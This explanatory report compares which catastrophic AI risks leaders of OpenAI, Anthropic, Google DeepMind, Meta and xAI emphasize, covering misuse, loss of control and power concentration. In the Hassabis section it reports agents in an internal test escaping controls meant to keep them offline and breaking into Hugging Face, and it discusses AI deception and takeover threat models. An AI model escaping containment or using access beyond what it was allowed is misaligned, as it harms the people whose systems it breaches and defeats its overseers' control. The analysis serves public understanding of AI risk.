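# Which catastrophic risks AI executives emphasize publicly and which they downplay

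## The risks, the speakers and how to judge emphasis

The leaders of the leading AI companies say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about which one. Some talk mostly about criminals or hostile states using AI to make weapons, and some about AI systems that people can no longer stop. Others have said that the bigger danger is missing out on the benefits. In *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Pillay compared several of these leaders in 2025 and found that they differed on which risks stand out and on what is at stake. Pillay wrote that these differences mattered because the US government then showed little interest in regulating AI, which left more of the decisions to the companies.

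A catastrophic risk is a danger of harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic loss or the permanent loss of human control over society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stand out among the companies whose leaders speak about such risks. All five build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

### The companies and their speakers

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and earns its money from subscriptions and from selling businesses and programmers access to its models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and software developers. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose models are used in Google's search engine, apps and cloud services. Google still earns most of its money from advertising.

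Hassabis does not speak for all of Google. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, reviewed what AI companies and their leaders had said up to late 2025. It found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but the company's own communications rarely do, and Google's top management does not.

Meta makes its money from advertising on its social networks. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has been answering questions about dangerous AI since at least 2016. In June 2025, Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. Wang now issues warnings too, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, put Meta's expected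 capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, nearly double the previous year's.

Elon Musk's xAI is no longer a separate firm. It bought the parent company of the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI in February 2026 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). SpaceX listed its shares in June, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). The business sells the Grok models, runs X and rents out computing capacity. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $7.56 billion, about half of SpaceX's total (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

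Some of that revenue comes from Anthropic and Google, which lease computing capacity from Musk. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put the Anthropic contract at $1.25 billion a month. Two of the other four companies are therefore both Musk's competitors and his customers. His best-known warnings about AI predate all this, and xAI is the clearer name for the company in those years.

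### What each risk means

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Executives usually call the person, group or state responsible a bad actor, and their standard examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. The important factor in these cases is uplift, which is how much more AI helps someone carry out a harmful task than the tools they already had. For example, a model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the book.

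Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, points out that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Amodei calls this danger autonomy risk. It differs from misuse in that no human wanted the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

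Speakers don't always separate misuse from loss of control. The Future of Life Institute quotes a 2025 remark in which Amodei spoke of "hardcore misuse in AI autonomy" as a threat to millions of lives. Real events could also involve both. If a criminal set an AI agent loose on a bank and then found that it would not stop, the event would begin as misuse and end as loss of control. A speaker's choice of label still matters because it assigns blame, either to somebody outside the company for misuse or to the product for loss of control.

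Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can lead to loss of control, but it doesn't always. A chatbot that flatters users who wanted honest advice is misaligned, but this is a nuisance rather than a loss of control unless nobody can retrain it or switch it off. People often treat the two terms as synonyms. The journalist Lovely, who has collected executives' statements on extinction risk, defines misalignment in passing as humanity losing control of a powerful AI.

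Depending on the definition, people could lose control of AI systems that have the right goals. The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. If people handed over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back, that description would fit even if every system did what its owner had asked. An executive who promises better alignment research therefore addresses only part of the concern about control.

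Power concentration means AI giving one person, company or government far more power than others can check. Ordinary market dominance falls short of that, because a dominant company still faces courts, regulators and rivals. Musk held 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX when it filed for its listing, according to Axios, so he controls the company, but it still has to obey the law. The catastrophic risk begins when AI lets its owner disregard such limits. A company that dominated the market for frontier models would be an obvious candidate for unchecked power, so it is easy to confuse the two.

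Pillay quotes Zuckerberg as saying in January 2025 that the best way to make sure AI "doesn't get out of control" is to distribute it fairly equally. Wide distribution could plausibly keep one company or government from holding too much power, but it does much less to address the risk of a system that disobeys its owner, and it gives more bad actors access to the technology.

Competitive dynamics are pressures on companies or states to build and release AI faster than safety work allows. They cause no deaths directly, but they make the other dangers more likely, and speakers use them as a reason to keep building AI. Amodei said in 2025 that building too fast risks losing control, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win.

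Job displacement is people losing work to AI. Whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on its scale and on the definition used. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a Chinese-led international group, puts employment among social effects that accumulate slowly. Its catastrophic category consists mainly of loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. By that standard, an executive who talks only about unemployment has not mentioned a catastrophic risk. Mass job loss can qualify under a definition that includes vast economic loss.

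### Signs of emphasis and forms of downplaying

Four signs help to judge how much a speaker emphasizes a risk: where it ranks in a list, how often the speaker returns to it, how concretely they describe it, and whether they make a policy request along with it.

Rank is the simplest of these, provided the speaker says what the ranking measures. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He added that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Within a few lines, he had ranked AI first by severity and the virus first by likelihood, so a reader could quote him selectively to show that he put either AI or biology at the top.

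A single interview can't show how often executives raise a risk; that takes a large body of their public statements. According to the Future of Life Institute's review, Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks regularly and without prompting, OpenAI's do so sometimes, and Meta's rarely. These are a reviewer's impressions, and they predate Wang's warnings of November 2026.

Concreteness is how much a speaker commits to. Asked in January 2023 for the worst case, Altman said "lights out for all of us," a phrase that doesn't specify how this would happen. When Amodei warned in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, he named a group, a number and a deadline, so events can prove him wrong. A speaker who accepts that possibility gives the risk more weight than one who speaks vaguely.

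A regulatory ask is a specific law, rule or exemption that a company requests from government. In 2023, Altman accompanied his warnings with one, urging senators to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. Two years later, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This change is better evidence of his emphasis than the wording of either testimony. It doesn't establish his motives, since licensing can also keep smaller competitors out.

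Signs of emphasis can also conflict for a single speaker. Musk said in February 2025 that he saw a 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity, but the Future of Life Institute found that his company, xAI, published nothing about extreme risks.

Downplaying a risk means ranking it low, reassuring the audience about it, or leaving it out. The term doesn't imply that the speaker is mistaken. Someone who ranks machine takeover last because the evidence for it looks weak has downplayed it, and may be right to do so.

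Reassurance deserves a close reading because it is often narrower than it sounds. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out," which treats missed opportunity as a risk but doesn't deny any particular danger. Zuckerberg's reassurance in April 2024 covered only the next year. He said that nothing he or others in the field were working on in that time came near the existential kind of risk.

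Lovely cites Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* as an example of silence about risk. The only risk Altman names in it is the effect on employment, and he plays that down too, saying that most jobs will change more slowly than people expect.

### Limits of the evidence

Much of what executives say about risk is in answer to questions that other people chose. In October 2023 a podcast host asked Amodei for his probability of doom, and he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%. He explained that this combined faults in the model, misuse by people, organizations or states, conflict that AI might provoke, and society's failure to cope. The figure is often repeated as an estimate of AI takeover, but it doesn't show which of these risks he feared most. When an interviewer asked again in November 2024, he said he had never liked the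 term, and that slowing down was the last thing anyone should want. Lovely takes this as a change in public emphasis. It probably was one, but an answer to a teasing follow-up question is weak evidence for it.

Editing can also affect which risk an executive seems to emphasize. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, Pichai said the downside of AI was humanity losing control of the technology. The presenter's voice-over then applied his remark to disinformation and fake images. Viewers may have heard a warning about loss of control or one about misuse, and it is unclear from Pichai's sentence which he meant.

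Chief executives also speak differently to senators, customers and shareholders, so a shift in tone between two occasions may reflect the audience. A single list shows only what a speaker put first on one day, and a person who ranks bioweapons first in an essay may still spend most interviews on jobs. Lovely and the Future of Life Institute both collected quotations with an interest in extinction risk, so remarks on other dangers were less likely to be included.

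An executive's silence about a risk in a single speech is the weakest evidence that they downplay it. Lovely notes that Altman, testifying under oath to the Senate in May 2023, did not mention extinction when a senator asked about his worst fears. Altman signed a public statement about extinction that same month, so the omission doesn't show that he had retreated from his "lights out" remark.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

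That statement was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a nonprofit, kept the text short to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to publicize how many experts and public figures took them seriously.

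Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories by company also includes two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk or anyone from Meta. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat as early as 2014, so his absence doesn't necessarily indicate a lack of concern. Meta's absence fits better with what its leaders were saying at the time.

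The sentence is strong evidence of emphasis on severity but weak evidence of emphasis on nearly anything else. It ranks AI against other global dangers but does not rank the dangers of AI against one another. It contains only a call for priority, with no law or rule that anyone could vote on. It gives no mechanism, so a reader cannot tell whether extinction would come from an engineered disease, a war or machines that nobody can stop. It also does not identify who would be responsible, and the comparisons do not make this clear, because governments start nuclear wars while a pandemic may be nobody's fault.

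This openness probably helped the Center collect signatures from rival companies, and it left each signatory free to specify the dangers later. Amodei did so within five months, listing model faults, misuse, conflict and a society that cannot cope. Hassabis has since singled out deception by AI systems, which he called "incredibly dangerous," and has compared AI to nuclear energy as a technology with both good and terrible uses. In July 2025, Altman listed misuse by an adversary ahead of loss of control. All three accounts are compatible with the sentence the men signed.

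## Anthropic and Dario Amodei's ranking of five risks

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), his most detailed account of what could go wrong with AI. He sorted the dangers into five groups: autonomy risks, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written from an advance copy, presented the essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless people step in quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

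Amodei's numbered list of dangers does not run from worst to least severe, because of the thought experiment he used to generate it.

### The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The thought experiment starts from what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be as little as one or two years away.

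He then takes the phrase literally and imagines that a country appears around 2027 with 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and that it can take ten actions for every one of ours. He asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about. Each of the five risks follows from a different assumption about how the country behaves and whom it serves.

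| Risk | Assumption about the country | How Amodei weighs the risk | Main measure he wants from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | It has goals of its own, which may be hostile | Real, though theory alone doesn't make it probable | Laws that make developers disclose their safety practices |
| Misuse for destruction | It obeys whoever hires it, including terrorists | A serious risk of a major biological attack within some years | Disclosure laws first, then perhaps rules aimed at bioweapons |
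| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator, a state or a company controls it | Probably deserves substantially more worry than misuse for destruction | No sales of chips or chip-making tools to China |
| Economic disruption | It trades peacefully with everyone | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | Progressive taxation |
| Indirect effects | It does good, but changes the world very fast | A catchall for unknown problems | None in particular |

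The device turns an unfamiliar technology into a familiar kind of security problem, which suits an essay meant to alert policymakers. But the country just appears, so the adviser never has to ask whether anyone should have built it. Amodei takes up that question near the end, where he argues that nobody can realistically stop the technology.

### What the order means

The order mainly serves the essay's exposition. Amodei wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," so it can't be a ranking by probability. It isn't a strict ranking by severity either. He puts individuals and small groups using AI to kill second and powerful actors using it to take control third, though he thinks people should probably worry more about the third risk than the second.

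Amodei orders the risks by a process of elimination. He turns to terrorists only after supposing that the AI systems do what humans want, to jobs only after setting the security risks aside, and to indirect effects only after supposing that people have dealt with everything else. Autonomy has to come first in this sequence because there is little point in asking who gives the orders until the systems follow them. Even a writer who thought loss of control was the least likely of the five risks would have to start with it.

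Severity seems to play some part lower in the ranking. The first three groups, which Amodei calls security risks, include mass death and permanent dictatorship. The last group includes people losing their sense of purpose or becoming addicted to AI companions. Amodei does not clearly rank autonomy against the seizure of power in the essay.

Sentences from the essay can mislead when quoted out of context. Amodei wrote that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about," but he was comparing it with other ways to cause destruction, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Elsewhere he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him.

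His policy requests give a better idea of his priorities. His firmest request is about the seizure of power. He wants the United States to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, and calls this perhaps the most important single action available. For autonomy risks, he asks for disclosure laws and says that stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence. By this measure, his top concern in January 2026 was an authoritarian state with powerful AI. He says he kept the autonomy request mild partly because many companies would bear the costs without believing in the danger, so its mildness is weaker evidence of how he ranks that risk.

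### His earlier estimates and priorities

Like the 10 to 25% he gave in October 2023, Amodei's other published probabilities combine several dangers, so they don't show how he ranks them. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%." According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and really well at 75%.

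These numbers show little change, since the 2025 figure equals the top of the 2023 range. They are also rough. The two chances he gave in 2025 add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome. Axios had asked for his p(doom), defined as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but his answer could cover any very bad result. In the January essay he gave no overall figure and wrote that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good." A 25% chance of disaster is consistent with good odds, although the two phrases give very different impressions.

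His views on timing have changed more. In 2023 he told Fortune that people shouldn't "freak out about" existential risks, because they lay at the far end of AI's exponential growth. That same month he told a Senate subcommittee that AI posed short-, medium- and long-term risks. He most wanted the senators to consider the medium-term risks, above all the chance that AI would help people carry out large biological attacks within two or three years. He classed the risk that increasingly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as long-term.

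Autonomy moved from last place in the testimony to first place in the essay, but the two lists are ordered on different principles, so the move alone doesn't show that Amodei had become more worried about it. His statement in the essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023 is better evidence.

Amodei also put risks from the models themselves before risks from their users in an earlier talk hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Recalling why Anthropic's founders thought the technology needed careful handling, he began with how unpredictable and hard to control the models are, then turned to what people might do with them.

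Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, focused instead on what AI could do for biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace and human meaning if people managed its risks. It also discussed AI-assisted repression, so his concern about authoritarian governments predates the five-part list. In the January 2026 essay, he used some of the benefits he had described in 2024 to introduce dangers. For example, he began his argument about mass unemployment by repeating his suggestion that AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20% a year.

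### The order of arrival in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei listed three dangers in the order he expected them to arrive. He wrote that cyber risks were already present, biological risks "may soon follow," and serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind." His main evidence for cyber risks was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape."

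In January, Amodei gave cyberattacks a single paragraph of their own, explaining that they were much less likely to kill people than biological attacks and that defenders had at least some hope of keeping up. In his June essay, he put cyber risks first because they had already arrived, but he wrote in a footnote that severe biological risks might be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be far worse.

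Loss of control comes first in Amodei's January list and last in his June sequence, but neither position shows how he ranks it, since one order is logical and the other chronological. The June sequence also leaves out the seizure of power, which Amodei discusses at length elsewhere in that essay.

Amodei's one real addition was automated AI research. In January, he treated AI that builds better AI as a reason to expect rapid progress and as a way for a leading country to pull further ahead, but not as one of his five risks. By June, it was one of four dangers for which he wanted mandatory testing, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic had published a report on the subject, *When AI builds itself*, on June 4. CFR called the report "arguably the most important development" in a month when the company was also in open dispute with the US government.

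### What the essay plays down

Amodei opened the January essay by asking people to avoid "doomerism," by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable.

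Amodei also called it "absurd" to dismiss the danger, and criticized US policymakers who denied that AI posed any risk. In a footnote he named the AI researcher Yann LeCun as someone who, as he understood it, believes that AI systems can't go rogue. He didn't name any of the doomers, which makes it hard to check whether anyone holds the views he attributes to them.

The idea Amodei dismissed most firmly in the essay was stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, which he called "fundamentally untenable." He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. He did see room for "a slight moderation." By denying chips to authoritarian countries, democracies could gain a lead of a few years and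 use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

### Objections to the framing

The most thorough criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the current path will probably kill everyone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he granted that Amodei's essay had many good parts for newcomers and was consistent with what Amodei had said before, and he agreed with it about chip exports. But he objected that Amodei treated extinction as a real possibility while discouraging people from speaking plainly about it or asking for costly measures to prevent it.

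Mowshowitz gave the term "autonomy risks" as an example. He wrote that it sounds civilized in a way that "AIs take over" or "everyone dies" does not, and that it gives readers who would rather not listen an easy way out. There is some evidence for this in Quartz, which summarized the essay as a map of bioterror, autocracy, labor upheaval and concentrated wealth, leaving out autonomy risks, the first item on Amodei's list. In Amodei's defense, his section on autonomy risks describes AI systems that might decide to exterminate humanity, which no attentive reader could take for a minor concern. But many more people read summaries than read 20,000 words, so the omission in Quartz suggests that the mild label still matters.

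Mowshowitz also accused Amodei of misrepresenting the pessimists by writing that their case assumes an AI system fixed on a single narrow goal. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who says that a superintelligent system that wanted a hundred things would be as dangerous as one that wanted a single thing, because power helps with almost any goal.

The best reply is that an AI system can have a reason to seek power without being driven by that reason. Many capable people could gain from more power but don't organize their lives around getting it, and training might produce AI systems with similar habits. This supports Amodei's doubt that disaster is inevitable, but his description of his opponents is still inaccurate, because Yudkowsky's argument never depended on a single goal.

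Mowshowitz argued that a country of geniuses would quickly design better AI, solve robotics and invent other technologies, so it makes little sense to plan for years in which its abilities stay roughly the same. One could answer that people have to survive this stage before they face more capable AI, and that if they don't, the later risks won't matter. That is a fair defense if the stage lasts long enough for tests and laws to take effect. Amodei gave a reason to doubt that it will when he wrote in the same essay that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help.

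Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger." The first statement concerns Anthropic's own conduct, while the second mostly concerns laws that bind everyone, and a government does need better grounds to coerce others than a company needs to restrain itself. But if the warning signs could be sudden and hard to spot, as Anthropic also said in 2023, a government that waited for them might act too late.

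Amodei also seems to hold two predictions to different standards. He faults pessimists for treating a theoretical argument about incentives as proof that AI systems will seek power. But his own case against a halt also rests largely on incentives, since he argues that AI is so valuable that authoritarian states would never agree to stop. He can reply that some political evidence supports his argument, because US policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules and export controls that Anthropic supported. That evidence makes a halt look unlikely, but it is far from showing that one is impossible. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown himself, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

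Some of the criticism concerned Amodei's own position. Quartz described the essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital." Amodei acknowledged the awkwardness by including AI companies among the actors who might seize power, although Mowshowitz found it curious that they came only fourth. The conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at the points where the argument suits Anthropic, though it doesn't make the warning false. The clearest of these points is the claim that someone else would build powerful AI anyway.

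### Other leaders at Anthropic

Amodei's colleagues have published less about how the risks compare. Windows Central quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder and the head of policy, likening Anthropic's research on what motivates its models to "doing an MRI." He said the purpose was to retrain any model that thought in a way dangerous to people. This shows that Clark takes autonomy risk seriously, but he wasn't comparing it with other risks.

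Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, emphasized a danger that Amodei's list doesn't name separately. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by about 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves, and he regarded that step as the ultimate risk. Amodei's position moved closer to Kaplan's between his January list and June 2026, when he treated automated research as a danger in its own right.

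The clearest difference comes from Evan Hubinger, a research leader below Anthropic's top executives. He heads Alignment Science, the team that studies how to make models pursue what people intend. In September 2026 he publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

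Hubinger's figure is compatible with Amodei's 25%, which covers bad outcomes short of extinction and has no deadline. The two men differed more about the remedy. In January, Amodei was optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, public disclosure and new laws could deal with autonomy risks. Eight months later, according to Axios, Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

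## Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis's two risks

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, names far fewer dangers than Amodei. Since at least April 2025, he has told interviewers that he worries mainly about bad actors repurposing AI to do harm and about AI systems becoming so autonomous that people struggle to control them.

### The formula from 2025 to 2026

Hassabis gave one of his fullest accounts of AI risk to TIME magazine in April 2025. Asked for the worst case in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described "two main buckets of risk." He began with misuse, saying that AI can serve good or bad purposes, so society has to give scientists access to powerful systems while denying it to would-be bad actors, from individuals to "rogue nations."

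Hassabis called the second category of risk "AGI risk itself." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He expected AI to become more autonomous over the next few years and eventually to improve itself. People would then need to understand what such systems were doing, stay in charge of them and build guardrails that the systems could not move.

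Hassabis named the same two risks at a London festival in June 2025. In their CNN report, *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*, Eadicicco and Stewart wrote that misuse concerned him most, but the remark they quote treats the two more evenly: "Both of those risks are important, challenging ones."

In February 2026 he repeated the same message at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. He named bad actors and loss of control as the two main threats in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline reprinted, and he named the same two on Bloomberg Television, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying there are "at least 2 risks that we've always worried about." "At least" allows for a third, but he didn't name one there.

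The word "always" isn't quite right either. In an interview with Perrigo in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis was worried about careless developers. He advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. A careless developer is neither a bad actor nor an AI system, so the later formula has no separate category for one. Hassabis still raises this concern, but now usually when he talks about the race between companies.

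### Which risk comes first

Hassabis named bad actors first in each of these interviews from 2025 and February 2026. He didn't say that misuse would be worse than loss of control, and he may just as well have named it first because it is the more immediate risk. At an event in December 2025, he described cyberattacks on energy and water systems as "probably almost already happening now," though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025).

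Hassabis made the timing explicit in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay on his personal website. He wrote that frontier models already posed problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological risks might soon emerge. He described keeping control of self-improving systems as a challenge "on the horizon." Amodei had published almost the same sequence of risks a month earlier.

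Hassabis was also more concrete about misuse. When Perrigo objected that his first answer wasn't a worst case, Hassabis said that someone could turn a system built to find cures into one that finds toxins. The example comes from his own field. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and runs a drug-discovery company. But he still didn't estimate how many people could die or mention extinction, although he had signed the 2023 statement about it.

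In June 2026 Hassabis joined Altman, Amodei and Wang in signing an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons, as Axios reported. The following month he said that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have advanced hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

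Hassabis was less specific about autonomy. He said on Bloomberg Television in Delhi that more independent systems had more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them," which could mean anything from deleting a file to causing a catastrophe.

This may be partly because he doesn't claim to know how large the risk is. Perrigo asked him whether AI systems would seek power and deceive people by default, or if this was only a remote possibility. Hassabis replied that "the risks are unknown," because winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, disagreed about them. He saw some evidence that AI might be easier to control than the greatest pessimists had expected, but he still thought the risk was significant.

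Hassabis also said that the right answer was probably "somewhere in the middle," which doesn't follow from the disagreement. If half the engineers expect a bridge to collapse and half expect it to stand, their disagreement isn't evidence that it will partly collapse. He drew a sounder practical conclusion, that researchers should measure the risk and deal with it in advance because waiting for proof could be extremely dangerous.

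By October 2026, Hassabis could cite actual incidents. At a summit in Dublin, he described that year's hacks by AI agents as "early warning shots" but said the systems involved weren't yet powerful enough to do major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026) reports his forecast that agents could cause serious incidents within one or two years unless companies and governments strengthened security.

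*谷歌首席科学家警告* ("Google's chief scientist warns"; Liu, 2026) connects the speech to several incidents. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Liu cautions that many of the incidents began in test environments and don't show that AI can already mount attacks beyond anyone's control. The incidents are still much closer to Hassabis's second risk than to his first, since no criminal had sent the agents.

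Hassabis's use of the phrase "warning shots" reflects the change. In July, he applied it to AI-driven cyber risks in an Axios interview that was largely about what new models could do and who might get hold of them. In Dublin, he used nearly the same words to describe what agents had already done.

The safest conclusion is that Hassabis used to describe autonomy as a problem for later and now gives it a deadline of a year or two. The evidence doesn't show that he now ranks loss of control first. Agents were the obvious topic in Dublin, where Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that rogue AI behavior had made 2026 a "sobering year." Hassabis's remedy also applies to both risks. According to Liu, he wanted the AI industry to learn from the safety practices of biology and nuclear technology, where people guard against accidents as well as theft.

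### What the two risks leave out

Hassabis's two risks are harm by people with bad intentions and harm by systems that don't do what people intended. They don't obviously cover harm from a system that works as intended and whose owner means no harm, such as economic disruption. Hassabis expects AI to create better jobs than it destroys, and he largely leaves the question of how to share the gains to economists.

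Hassabis also omits concentrated power. At Stanford in 2026, the university's president, Jonathan Levin, asked him about public fears of AI, including state control and the size of technology companies. Hassabis replied that the public was right to be concerned, then talked mostly about disruption, uncertainty and the need to spread the benefits, which he said should not go only to "a few companies or even a few nations" (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

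Sharing benefits is different from sharing power. A company could give everyone free medicine and still be too powerful for any court to restrain. Hassabis came somewhat closer to addressing who decides when he told Fortune (2026) that the people making AI shouldn't all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." But he was arguing for a global perspective on how to use AI and didn't propose any limit on what its makers could do.

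Google's own conduct doesn't fit the formula either. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. By 2025, according to Perrigo, it was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Eadicicco and Stewart note that in February 2025 Google also removed from its website a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

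Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms. He added that anyone could already use capable open models for anything. The availability of open models is a reasonable defense of selling ordinary AI services, because a buyer Google refused could get something similar elsewhere, but it is a weaker defense of custom work for governments, which they can't easily get elsewhere. He defended that work by arguing that Google had a moral duty to help with cyber defense and biosecurity because it was the best in the world at them.

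In July 2026, Hassabis emphasized to Axios that risks would come from the leading companies' own future models as well as from open ones. He was warning about what the models will be able to do and didn't address what Google might choose to do with them.

A government that uses AI lawfully to stay in power is harder to fit into the formula. Suppose an elected government passes a law that lets it search every citizen's messages with AI, then prosecutes its opponents for minor offenses the police would never have noticed. The system does what its operators ask, so this isn't loss of control. It counts as misuse only if the government is a bad actor.

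Hassabis's account of misuse can cover harmful but legal uses by governments, since he has included nation states among the possible bad actors. But his remedy is to restrict bad actors' access, and a government can buy the system, build its own or compel a company to provide one. The safety tests he proposed in July wouldn't necessarily help. They would look mainly for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, so a model that was merely very good at reading messages could pass.

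Perrigo raised the related possibility that AGI might take away citizens' power to refuse work and to threaten to overthrow the state, which had helped them win democracy. Hassabis answered "Maybe," but did not add this danger to his list of risks. He said that democracy had problems too, that something better might replace it, and that the world would need a new political philosophy.

Hassabis's two risks correspond roughly to the first two of Amodei's five, in reverse order. Unlike Hassabis, Amodei gives the seizure of power its own category.

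### Google DeepMind's own categories and Sundar Pichai

Google DeepMind's researchers list more risks than Hassabis does in interviews. In April 2025, the month of the TIME interview, they published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are harms an AI system causes that neither it nor any person intended. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

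After naming all four, the researchers concentrated on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment. These are close to Hassabis's two risks, which suggests that his formula covers the part of the problem his laboratory thinks engineers can work on, and isn't just a simplification for journalists.

Hassabis drew a similar line in his July essay, which covered technical risks first and then economic and philosophical questions that "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone." It is sensible for a chief executive not to claim to have the answers to political questions. But he describes those questions as ones that remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges," which makes them sound like a later stage, even though the government in the example above could act before AGI arrives.

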